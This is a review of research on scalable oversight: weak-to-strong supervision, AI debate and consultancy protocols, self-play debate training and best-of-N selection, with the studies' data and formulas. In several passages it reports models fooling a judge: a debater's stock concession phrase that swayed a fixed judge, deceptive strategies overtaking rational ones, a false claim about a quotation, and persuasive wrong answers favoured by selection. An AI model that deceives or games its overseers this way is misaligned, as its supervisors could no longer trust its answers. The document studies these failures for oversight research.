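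A student can be more accurate than the labels it trains on because a large pretrained model can already do much of what the task requires, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. On 22 language classification tasks, students from the GPT-4 family trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three kinds of task tested (the third was chess), predicting preferences is the closest to supplying a reward for training.

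Burns and colleagues also found that the result depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes. In initial tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were hard to imitate. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, though larger students copied fewer. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but identifying that point requires true labels. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

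So a supervisor's accuracy was already an incomplete guide to the student's before anyone brought in debate.

### Debates as extra input for the supervisor

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a strong model to help build its own supervisor. The small model was Qwen-7B and the large one was Qwen-14B. They took up to 20,000 examples from each of four datasets: SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which test science knowledge and reading comprehension, and AnthropicHH, which contains human preferences between chatbot responses. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no classification task and split the examples in half.

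Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each example for three turns. One argued that the proposed answer was correct, the other argued that it was incorrect and attacked its opponent's case, and then the first replied. Lang's team attached the transcript to the example and fine-tuned Qwen-7B on the first half of the data, using the true labels. They did this four times, with a different set of debates each time. To label each example in the second half, the team averaged the probabilities that the four resulting supervisors predicted. They then trained a fresh Qwen-14B on those labels.

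The supervisor here learned from thousands of examples with true labels how much weight to give each kind of argument, whereas the judge in most debate experiments has to work out from a prompt whom to believe. A debater who misleads in a predictable way can therefore still give the supervisor useful information.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Except in the first row, it is the accuracy of Qwen-14B after training.

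| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student of that supervisor | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| The same, with a confidence term | 91.4 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 49.5 |
| The same, with another modified loss | 91.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| Student of one supervisor with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student of four supervisors sharing the same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
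| Student of four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Trained on true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On SciQ, the full method raised PGR from 44% to 76%, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the gap PGR is measured against is small. The 70% PGR on AnthropicHH means very little, since even the model trained on true labels scored 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

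Debate with a single supervisor added at most 0.2 points over ordinary weak-to-strong training. Four supervisors that shared the same debates did barely better. Most of the gain appeared only when each supervisor was given a different debate about the example. Averaging over several samples of the strong model's arguments may therefore matter more than the exchange of arguments within any one debate. Accuracy fell when debates ran longer than three turns, and Lang and colleagues think this was because Qwen-14B had trouble processing the longer transcripts.

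Lang's team also tried getting text from the strong model through consultancy with assigned answers and through market-making, in which a single debater argued against whichever answer the plain supervisor had chosen. Debate trained better students than either method on all four datasets. But debate ran for three turns and the alternatives for one, and the team calls consultancy a weak baseline.

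The study doesn't show whether the more accurate supervisor trained the better student, because it reports accuracy for the supervisor without debate but not for the supervisors with debates. The students improved, so the labels were more useful in some way. The labels may have been right more often, or the averaged probabilities may have become a better guide to which labels to trust. The PGR figures can't separate these explanations, because they all use the accuracy of the supervisor without debate as the baseline, even for students that learned from other supervisors.

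### A supervisor that only reads the debate

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tried debate on SciQ in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, and reported both accuracies. Their supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-chat, a small chat model with no training on the task. Two copies of Qwen-7B wrote opposing explanations, one for the proposed answer and one against. In the second and third rounds, each copy rewrote its explanation after reading the other's. The supervisor read the latest pair and replied "Yes" or "No". A Qwen-7B student then trained on 5,000 of these replies as labels.

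In a second approach, the strong model wrote background on the question without arguing for either side. The team repeated this labelling procedure eleven times and combined the results.

| What the supervisor read | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
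| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background information, eleven runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Here, the supervisors and their students rank in the same order by accuracy, apart from one tie between students. Debate lowered the accuracy of both, and background information raised it. From the worst labels to the best, supervisor accuracy rose 12.6 points but student accuracy rose only 3.2, or about a quarter of a point for each point of label accuracy. The test set had about 2,000 examples, so each student's score has a standard error of nearly one point, and the first four students are hard to tell apart. Most of the evidence that the rankings agree comes from the two rows with background information.

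Sang's team suggest that debate failed because the 1.8B model couldn't follow long, conflicting arguments. In their example, the proposed answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies was "hydrogen". The supervisor accepted this answer after reading both explanations but rejected it when asked directly. However, the debate prompt also required a bare "Yes" or "No", while the direct prompt let the model write out its reasons, so the arguments may not fully explain the mistake. The general pattern fits earlier experiments by Kenton's team, in which the weakest judge was more accurate answering alone than after a debate.

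They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite, factual answers, but Lang's results on the same dataset were the opposite of theirs. The results seem more likely to differ because Lang's supervisor was larger and had learned from true labels how to use a transcript.

Sang and colleagues drew equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" labels for training, which weakens the link between a supervisor's accuracy and the quality of its labels. For example, two hypothetical judges could each be 65% accurate on a pool in which half the answers are right. The first accepts 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, so its training set is 65% correct. The second is more lenient and accepts 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Its "Yes" labels are correct 59% of the time and its rarer "No" labels 87.5% of the time, so a training set with equal numbers of each is 73% correct.

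### Similar accuracy, different students

Experiments without debate in the same study provide a sharper test of whether accuracy determines training value. Sang's team combined several versions of a GPT-2 supervisor, a technique known as bagging. In one setup, each supervisor trained on a different random sample of the data. In another, each predicted from a different layer of the same network. The combined supervisors then labelled SciQ examples to train larger GPT-2 models.

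| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2 large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Small, random samples combined | 68.9% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Medium, random samples combined | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Medium, layers combined | 71.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Sang and colleagues point to the last two rows, where the supervisor that combined layers was slightly more accurate but trained slightly worse students. These differences are all below one point, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

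The second and third rows are stronger evidence, because their supervisors differ by half a point while the XL students differ by 4.8 points. Combining small supervisors raised their accuracy by 2.8 points but did not change the XL student's accuracy. Gradient boosting combines them differently, by training each new supervisor to correct the mistakes of those before it. It raised the small supervisor's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5%, but the XL student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.9%.

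One possible explanation is that averaging several small models mostly removes their random errors, which a student trained on thousands of labels averages out anyway. If so, bagging corrected the mistakes that would have done the least harm and left the small model's systematic misconceptions in the labels. Likewise, a debate protocol might raise judging accuracy by the same amount either by catching careless slips or by correcting the judge's misconception about a whole class of questions. The second improvement should help the student much more, but no one has yet compared the two in a debate experiment.

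The choice of which labels to keep can matter more than how many are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, then kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. The network learned from true labels on a different benchmark. In one test on multiple-choice questions, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, which was 43.1% accurate, and the student was OLMo2-13B, which scored 73.8% before this training. Training on randomly chosen supervisor labels raised the student's score to 74.7%. Training on the same number of top-rated labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. The supervisor was the same model throughout, so its overall accuracy could not have predicted the difference.

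These results also show a weakness in PGR. The student trained on random labels recovered 83% of the gap by Burns's formula, because its supervisor was so poor, but training had improved it by less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use the untrained student as their baseline, and by that measure the student recovered 12%. A high PGR in a debate experiment could likewise reflect what the student knew before training.

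Their mathematics experiments used reinforcement learning, with the supervisor's answers as the answer key. Three supervisors that solved 4.3%, 10.9% and 18.9% of problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, each trained Qwen3-8B. Without filtering, the students reached 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8%. The best supervisor was more than four times as accurate as the worst, but the students' scores differed by only about one percentage point. The most accurate supervisor, a copy of the student, did not produce the best result. Runs on true labels varied by a similar amount, so the order of the last two students may be due to chance.

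A supervisor's calibration may be as important as its accuracy. A supervisor is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that a weak supervisor needs both good calibration and good accuracy. An oversight protocol could improve calibration without changing any yes-or-no verdicts, and judging accuracy would then stay the same.

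### Errors that the student inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give a mathematical account of when a less accurate supervisor is the better choice. They ask how a developer with several imperfect supervisors should choose among them or combine their labels. They judge a supervisor by the errors that remain after the student has learned from it.

Let $f$ be the true function from inputs to labels, and let a supervisor supply $g=f+e$, where $e$ is its error. Suppose the student is a linear model on fixed features. Fitting it to the labels with squared loss amounts to a projection $P$, which keeps whatever part of $g$ the features can express and drops the rest. Write $Q=I-P$ for the dropped part, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the mean squared size of a function. Then

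$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=\|Qf\|^2+\|Pe\|^2.$$

The term $\|Qf\|^2$ is the student's error when it learns from true labels, and it is the same for every supervisor. The student also inherits the supervisor's errors that it can express, $\|Pe\|^2$, and filters out the rest, $\|Qe\|^2$. It beats its supervisor when $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$.

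For instance, suppose a supervisor overrates long answers, and the student's features carry no information about length. The student cannot reproduce that bias, however large it is. Take two supervisors with made-up errors, and a student that could learn the task perfectly from true labels:

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the student can express | 1 | 4 |
| Errors the student filters out | 8 | 0 |
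| Supervisor's total error | 9 | 4 |
| Student's error | 1 | 4 |

Supervisor 1 makes more than twice as much error as supervisor 2 but trains the better student. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate mixture of their labels weights supervisor 1 at 31% and supervisor 2 at 69%. A student trained on that mixture has an error of 2.0, which is higher than if it had trained on supervisor 1's labels alone. The best mixture for the student weights supervisor 1 at 80% and reduces the error to 0.8.

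Li and Cai prove that choosing the most accurate mixture of two supervisors can multiply the student's avoidable error by any factor, compared with the mixture that trains the student best. In the examples they construct to prove this, weighting by accuracy gives almost no weight to the supervisor the student should rely on. In another example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie outside what the student can represent.

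More unlabelled data will not always show which supervisor to prefer. Li and Cai describe two supervisors and two possible truths that produce the same unlabelled observations. The student should put a weight of 5/8 on the first supervisor under one truth and 3/8 under the other. A student trained on the first supervisor alone would be worse than that supervisor in one case and better in the other. The developer cannot tell which case is real by studying where the supervisors disagree, and so needs some true labels. The number of labels needed to choose a mixture depends on the number of supervisors, not on the number of features the student has. With four supervisors, at most three quantities about the truth remain unknown.

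The proofs require squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model meets the second requirement if it uses the same settings for every supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model does not, because it changes the features during training. In the experiments of Lang and Sang, "errors the student can express" would therefore have no fixed meaning. A large network can express almost any error given enough examples, so it is more useful to ask which errors it learns quickly. Burns's observations about errors that are hard to imitate also suggest this, but Li and Cai's formula cannot quantify them.

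Li and Cai cite experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) as evidence that the gains from weak-to-strong training depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose each would get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If they miss the same 20, with the same wrong answers, the labels can't correct any of the student's errors, and training may make it more confident in them. If they miss different questions, the labels are right on all 20 that the student would get wrong. The labels are also wrong on 20 that the student would get right, but there it has knowledge that can counteract them.

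This raises a problem for debate, because in both Lang's and Sang's experiments the debaters were copies of the student before training. If the supervisor defers to them, its labels may share the student's errors. Judging accuracy would rise on questions that the strong model gets right and the supervisor had got wrong, but the student needed little help with those. Such help can still be useful, since the background information in Sang's experiments also came from a copy of the student and improved the student by 2.2 points. The supervisor had gained 7.3 points, however, and the student's similarity to its copy might explain part of the difference. One could test this by holding label accuracy fixed and comparing debaters from the student's own model family with debaters from another.

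### Labels fixed before training

In most of these experiments, the student learns to classify answers it did not write, and in all of them the labels are fixed before training starts. The student therefore cannot try an answer, see whether the judge accepts it, and adjust. In the earlier example with judge X, persuasive wrong answers make up 2% of the labelled pool and stay at 2% throughout training, whereas a model rewarded by a judge that scores its answers during training could write more of them.

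Fixed labels therefore limit the damage. A student that imitates its supervisor completely ends up about as accurate as the supervisor on similar questions, though Sang's GPT-2 students sometimes finished slightly below theirs. Egashira's "python" model, which could search for its checker's flaw, had no such lower limit on its accuracy. Uzunoğlu's mathematics runs fall in between, because the student writes its own solutions but earns rewards by matching answers fixed in advance. It can gain reward from an error in the answer key only by arriving at the same wrong answer, however persuasive its solution is.

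The fixed labels may also obscure how useful an adversarial critic is. Neither group trained its debaters to win, and no student had an incentive to write answers that a critic would need to expose. A debate protocol that adds one point to a student's accuracy here might add much more, or nothing, once the student can adapt to the judge.

The protection also doesn't last if the student is then used to supply rewards. In the preference task that Burns and colleagues studied, the student is a reward model. A chatbot trained against this reward model could learn to exploit any errors the model had inherited from its labels, as in Gao's experiments. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a chatbot against it.

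## Training debaters by self-play and judging them again

Lang's and Sang's teams prompted their models to debate but never rewarded them for winning. A model trained to win might learn to find better evidence, which would help the judge, or it might learn tricks that mislead the judge. Researchers test this by training a model to win debates and then measuring the judge's accuracy again.

The researchers train the model by self-play, in which it debates a copy of itself and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. They save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at several stages of training. A checkpoint's win rate against the others shows whether training made the model more persuasive. The researchers then have each checkpoint debate itself, so that neither side is stronger, and record how often the judge picks the right answer. If accuracy rises along with the win rate, the pressure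 to win is producing arguments that help the judge. Khan's team had made a similar comparison using best-of-N sampling, but training can change a model's behavior much more than sampling can.

### Claude 2 debaters at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used two-choice QuALITY questions about stories that the judge could not read. Claude 2 wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. As in Khan's experiments, software verified the arguments' quotations. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, then chose an answer.

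The reward depended on the judge's *logits*, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a logit of 2 and answer B a logit of 0.5, the argument for A earned 1.5 and the argument for B earned −1.5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then trained the debater on both arguments. (The reward also included a score from a preference model, but later runs showed that it was unnecessary.)

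At the same time, Radhakrishnan trained the judge to predict the true answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answer choices stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so the gain came from training the judge. The debaters became more persuasive, but for any given version of the judge, stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy.

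Radhakrishnan suspects that the models were not yet capable enough for the effect to appear. The measurements may also have been too noisy to show it. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about two points, so a gain of a few points would be easy to miss.

In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a stock phrase. When defending the wrong answer, it began by conceding that the right one might seem correct at first, and this persuaded the judge. This is a mild case of judge hacking, since the phrase contains no evidence about the story. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem, but that training used the true answers, which developers don't have for the tasks that most need oversight.

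### A fixed judge and smaller debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the test at New York University in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, and also trained consultants for comparison.

The debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, that could read a whole story. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model whose only disadvantage was not seeing the story. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, as in Khan's experiments. The two debaters wrote their opening speeches simultaneously, then each wrote a second speech after reading the opponent's opening. A consultant wrote two speeches for an assigned answer.

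Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was a poor judge of consultancy. It sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant was trained to persuade, and its stated confidence was usually too high. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies from earlier studies, none of them containing Llama's speeches. It learned to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence, including the roughly 10% of verdicts that were wrong.

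Llama first learned the format from 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues refer to the result as the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning. They then collected preference data through *branching rollouts*:

1. Choose one side as the target. The target writes two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent writes one.
2. Each opening starts a separate branch of the debate. In each branch, the target writes two versions of its second speech, and the opponent writes one.
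3. The judge reads the four complete transcripts and reports its confidence in the target's answer for each.
4. The score of a second speech is the confidence for its transcript. The score of an opening speech is the average for the two transcripts that contain it.

Each rollout yields three pairs of speeches, one of openings and two of second speeches. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer at the same point in the debate. Each side served once as the target on each of 1,252 questions, so one round of data collection produced 7,512 pairs. The team ran two rounds, using the improved model to generate the second.

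### Training on the judge's confidence

The team trained Llama on these pairs with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO learns only which of two outputs is better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference in the judge's confidence. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the scores of two speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$, written in response to the same prompt $x$. The loss is

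$$\mathcal L=H(P,P_\theta)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where

$$P=\sigma(\gamma C_0-\gamma C_1),\qquad P_\theta=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.
- $P$ is the target: how strongly the model should prefer $y_0$ to $y_1$. The constant $\gamma$, which was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, sets how much a difference in confidence matters. In debate, scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 0.80, while scores of 0.70 and 0.68 give 0.53. Ordinary DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases.
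- $P_\theta$ is the model's current preference. It depends on how much training has changed each speech's probability compared with the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$, set at 0.5, limits how far the model needs to move to match a target.
- $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$.
- The last term raises the probability of the higher-scoring speech, $y_w$, with a small weight, $\alpha=0.005$. (The paper prints this term as $+\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$, but minimizing that would lower the probability. The form here follows the paper's description.)

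If the model matched every target exactly and the small last term were absent, it would multiply each speech's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{(\gamma/\beta)C}$. The formula is the same as in the earlier example with judges X and Y, with the judge's confidence as the reward and $\beta/\gamma$, or 1/14, as the KL penalty. If a speech earned ten percentage points more confidence than its rival, the ratio of its probability to the rival's would grow about fourfold. Real training moves the model only part of the way towards this.

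The graded targets seem to have helped. In a trial round, two other versions that used the judge's confidence beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates, and both narrowly lost to the version the team adopted.

### Stronger debaters, more accurate judges

Training made the debaters more persuasive. The SFT model's estimated win rate against an average checkpoint was 31%, and the fully trained model's was 67%. In direct matches, the trained model beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time. Consultants also became more persuasive, with the judge accepting the SFT consultant's answer 36% of the time and the trained consultant's about 50%.

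On 433 held-out questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the SFT model ($p<10^{-6}$). The debaters' rewards never used the true answers, so this gain was a by-product of training to win. The judge's accuracy showed no clear trend as consultants became more persuasive.

Khan's team found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan's judge agreed with its strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Their judge had learned not to defer so readily, which may be why its accuracy held steady. If so, some of the accuracy loss that Khan's team attributed to consultancy came from a judge that deferred too readily.

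It is less clear why Arnesen's team found a gain where Radhakrishnan did not. The second round of speeches cannot explain it, because Arnesen's one-turn debaters also made the judge more accurate as they improved. A more likely explanation is that Arnesen's team started with a weaker debater. Radhakrishnan's Claude 2 already wrote fairly competent arguments, whereas Arnesen's Llama-3-8B had much to learn about using evidence from a story. The 4-point gain may come from learning the basics, in which case further training would add less. Arnesen's team, however, sees signs that further training would continue to raise accuracy.

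*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar relationship on QuALITY by changing the debaters' prompts instead of their weights. The researchers began with 35 debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. After each tournament, they dropped the losing half of each family and had a language model write variants of the winners. After 20 generations, a strategy's Elo rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy ($r=0.892$). But this figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model and only ten questions. It also includes a family of deliberately inept strategies, for which the researchers discarded the *best* performers instead. Very bad arguments lose debates and leave the judge uninformed, so that family alone could account for much of the correlation. In a run with 100 questions,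 deceptive strategies overtook rational ones during the last two generations.

### Three ways of judging a consultant

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once. The judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and reads speeches by models that have seen each other's arguments. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues judged their consultants in three ways:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy | When the SFT model would pick the right answer | When it would pick the wrong one |
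|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers, read together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, by debaters who read each other's openings | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

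The accuracies are averages over all checkpoints. The last two columns divide the questions by difficulty. The team asked the SFT model which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time.

Hearing both sides accounts for about 4 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, and comparing them directly accounts for another 3, which leaves only 2 for everything that requires an opponent. Arnesen's team found little sign that refutation influenced the verdicts, although Irving, Christiano and Amodei had expected debate to work by having each debater expose the other's mistakes.

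All three consultancy rows in the table use the same consultants, which had trained to persuade a judge that read only one side. The team did not train a model under double or ensembled consultancy, so the table compares four ways of judging but only two ways of training. Developers therefore can't conclude from it that double consultancy is almost as good as debate as a training signal.

The one-turn runs separate the effects of training and judging more cleanly. With one speech per side, a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from the speakers' training or prompts. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, so telling the debaters in their prompts that they faced an opponent seems to have made little difference by itself. From the halfway point, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint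 than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the lead over the final consultant was not statistically significant. Rebuttal cannot explain this lead, because the debaters had not seen the rival speech. However, a debater's reward during training depended on the rival speech as well as its own, and this seems to have taught the debaters to write more useful arguments.

### More quotations and less repetition

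The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the SFT model did, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer than its own SFT model. The consultant's drop was barely significant because the amount it quoted varied so much. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was already in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes superficial tactics less effective. An unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech full of evidence. If repetition works equally well for right and wrong answers, rewarding it will make a model more persuasive without helping the judge tell which answer is right.

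But a longer quotation is not always better evidence. In one debate that the paper reprints, about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, a trained debater ends both of its speeches with the same passage about him kicking a broken elevator, which has almost nothing to do with the question. Its opponent claims that a quotation does not appear in the story, then quotes the same sentence. The judge can ignore this false claim because the software has verified the quotation, but few tasks allow such a check.

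To test whether the new tactics would work on another judge, the team also had GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The team says this suggests that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned what appealed to one judge.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is probably less sharp than the two correlations suggest. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation. GPT-4o also lacked the fine-tuning that had made the first judge less deferential to consultants, so the two judges may have differed more on consultancy than on debate from the start. A high correlation shows only that the same debaters persuade both judges, and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same company and may well share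 some weaknesses.

### Debaters do not choose their answers

The authors caution that the effect is small and that they tested only reading comprehension, where Kenton's team had found debate more useful than elsewhere. The debaters knew more than the judge because they could read the story, but the authors doubt that this is a good substitute for a gap in reasoning ability. The judge was probably the better reasoner here. A stronger debater might also learn to win with long, confusing arguments that its opponent cannot refute briefly, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 based on debates between people.

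The study has a more basic limit as a test of training value. The experimenters assigned each debater its answer, and each preference pair compared two speeches for the *same* answer, so the loss could not teach the model which answer to give. The model learned to argue better for whatever it was told to defend, right or wrong. Debate might have made it better at answering questions as a side effect, but the study's main outcome was judging accuracy.

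In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, Julian Michael acknowledged that debate had made supervisors more accurate, whereas the goal was to make the trained models more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues later drew the same distinction when they trained a model that chooses its own answer.

Self-play tests whether a protocol's advantage survives when the speakers learn to win, which fixed models cannot test. Debate kept its advantage on QuALITY. But training gave the models no control over the wrong answers, which people had written before the experiment began. In the earlier example, training with judge X produced a bad model because the model could shift towards persuasive wrong answers. The debaters on QuALITY could not make that shift, because the share of speeches defending a wrong answer was fixed at half throughout training.

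The split by difficulty gives a rough idea of what might happen if the model could choose which answer to defend. If the SFT model defended its preferred answer to every question, the judge in a debate would accept that answer in 82.5% of the cases where it was right and 34.3% of the cases where it was wrong. The difference between these rates, Youden's $J$, is 0.48, compared with 0.44 for double consultancy and 0.39 for ensembled consultancy. The protocols rank in the same order by $J$ as by accuracy, and all three would at first push the model towards right answers.

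If the model then learned to pick whichever answer the judge favored, and the debates stayed just as informative, it would be right about 77% of the time, up from 66%. With only two answers to choose from, training value would be close to judging accuracy. A model that writes its own answers isn't restricted to two, so it can look for errors that the judge will accept and that no dataset contains.

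## Best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training

The most direct way to measure how well a protocol trains a model is to train one with it, but training runs are expensive and hard to interpret. Their results depend on the learning rate and many other settings as well as on the protocol. For example, Siegel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, so their runs with and without a critic differed in learning rate as well as in the critic. Outside researchers also have no access to the weights of the strongest commercial models. Several groups have therefore looked for experiments that predict training results without changing any weights.

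### Three kinds of experiment without training

- **Statistics at the starting point.** Researchers run the protocol on fixed models and compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers, as Elasky and colleagues did. The results indicate where the first steps of training would lead, but judge X in the earlier example looks excellent at that point.
- **Repeated sampling.** Researchers draw many outputs for each question and shift probability towards those the judge prefers. This approximates a model that has already trained for a while, but it can only use outputs that the starting model produces.
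- **In-context or prompt optimization.** Researchers change what the model reads, for instance by showing it the results of earlier debates or by evolving its instructions, as Reedi's team did. The model may arrive at strategies it would not have tried otherwise. But it learns by a different process from reinforcement learning, so it may find different ones.

Gao and colleagues provide the argument for using best-of-N, a form of repeated sampling, in place of training. They found that reinforcement learning has to move a model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, to have the same effect as best-of-N. At equal proxy scores, however, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning did a little worse at first and later reached a higher peak. Best-of-N may therefore show roughly how much true quality improves for a given rise in the judge's score,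 even if training would raise that score much further.

### Selecting critiques, then answers

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the first study by the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, applies this idea to proposer–critic debate. The procedure for each question is:

1. Sample $N=50$ answers from the proposer.
2. Sample $M=50$ critiques of each answer.
3. Have the judge read each answer with each of its critiques and say "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is right. The score is the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".
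4. For each answer, select among the critiques in the critic's interest, favouring those that lead to low scores. The expected score under this selection is the answer's value.
5. Select among the answers in the proposer's interest, favouring those with high values.
6. Compute the probability that the selected answer is truly right. This is the *proposer's accuracy*.

If both selections were as strong as possible, the procedure would pick the answer that best survives its most damaging critique:

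$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,\min_k\,J(a,k),$$

where $J(a,k)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ after critique $k$. The team uses weaker selection so that it can vary the optimization pressure. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest value. If the answers are ranked from 1 (lowest) to $N$ (highest), the chance of keeping the answer with rank $r$ is

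$$P_n(r)=\left(\frac rN\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}N\right)^n.$$

The first term is the probability that no draw outranks the answer. The second term subtracts the probability that every draw ranks below it. The critic's selection, best-of-$m$, uses the same formula with the ranking reversed. The formula requires no new sampling, so one set of outputs is enough to compute the result for every combination of $n$ and $m$.

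### A pool of four answers

This constructed example has four answers and two critiques of each. The critic makes no selection ($m=1$), so an answer's value is the average of its two scores.

| Answer | Truly right? | Score without a critic | Scores after each critique | Value with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 |
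| D | No | 0.20 | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.10 |

With $n=2$, the top-ranked answer has a probability of $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$, and the others have $5/16$, $3/16$ and $1/16$. Without a critic, the ranking is A, B, C, D, so the chance of keeping a right answer is $5/16+3/16$, or 50%. With a critic, B and C take the top two places, and the chance is $7/16+5/16$, or 75%. Stronger selection widens the difference:

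| | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=4$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's accuracy, no critic | 50% | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| Proposer's win rate, no critic | 63% | 77% | 85% | 89% |
| Proposer's accuracy, with critic | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Proposer's win rate, with critic | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The win rate is the average score of the selected answer. Without a critic, the win rate rises while accuracy falls, because selection increasingly favours answer A, which is wrong but persuasive. With a critic, one of the critiques of A exposes the mistake, which is enough to lower A's score below those of both right answers.

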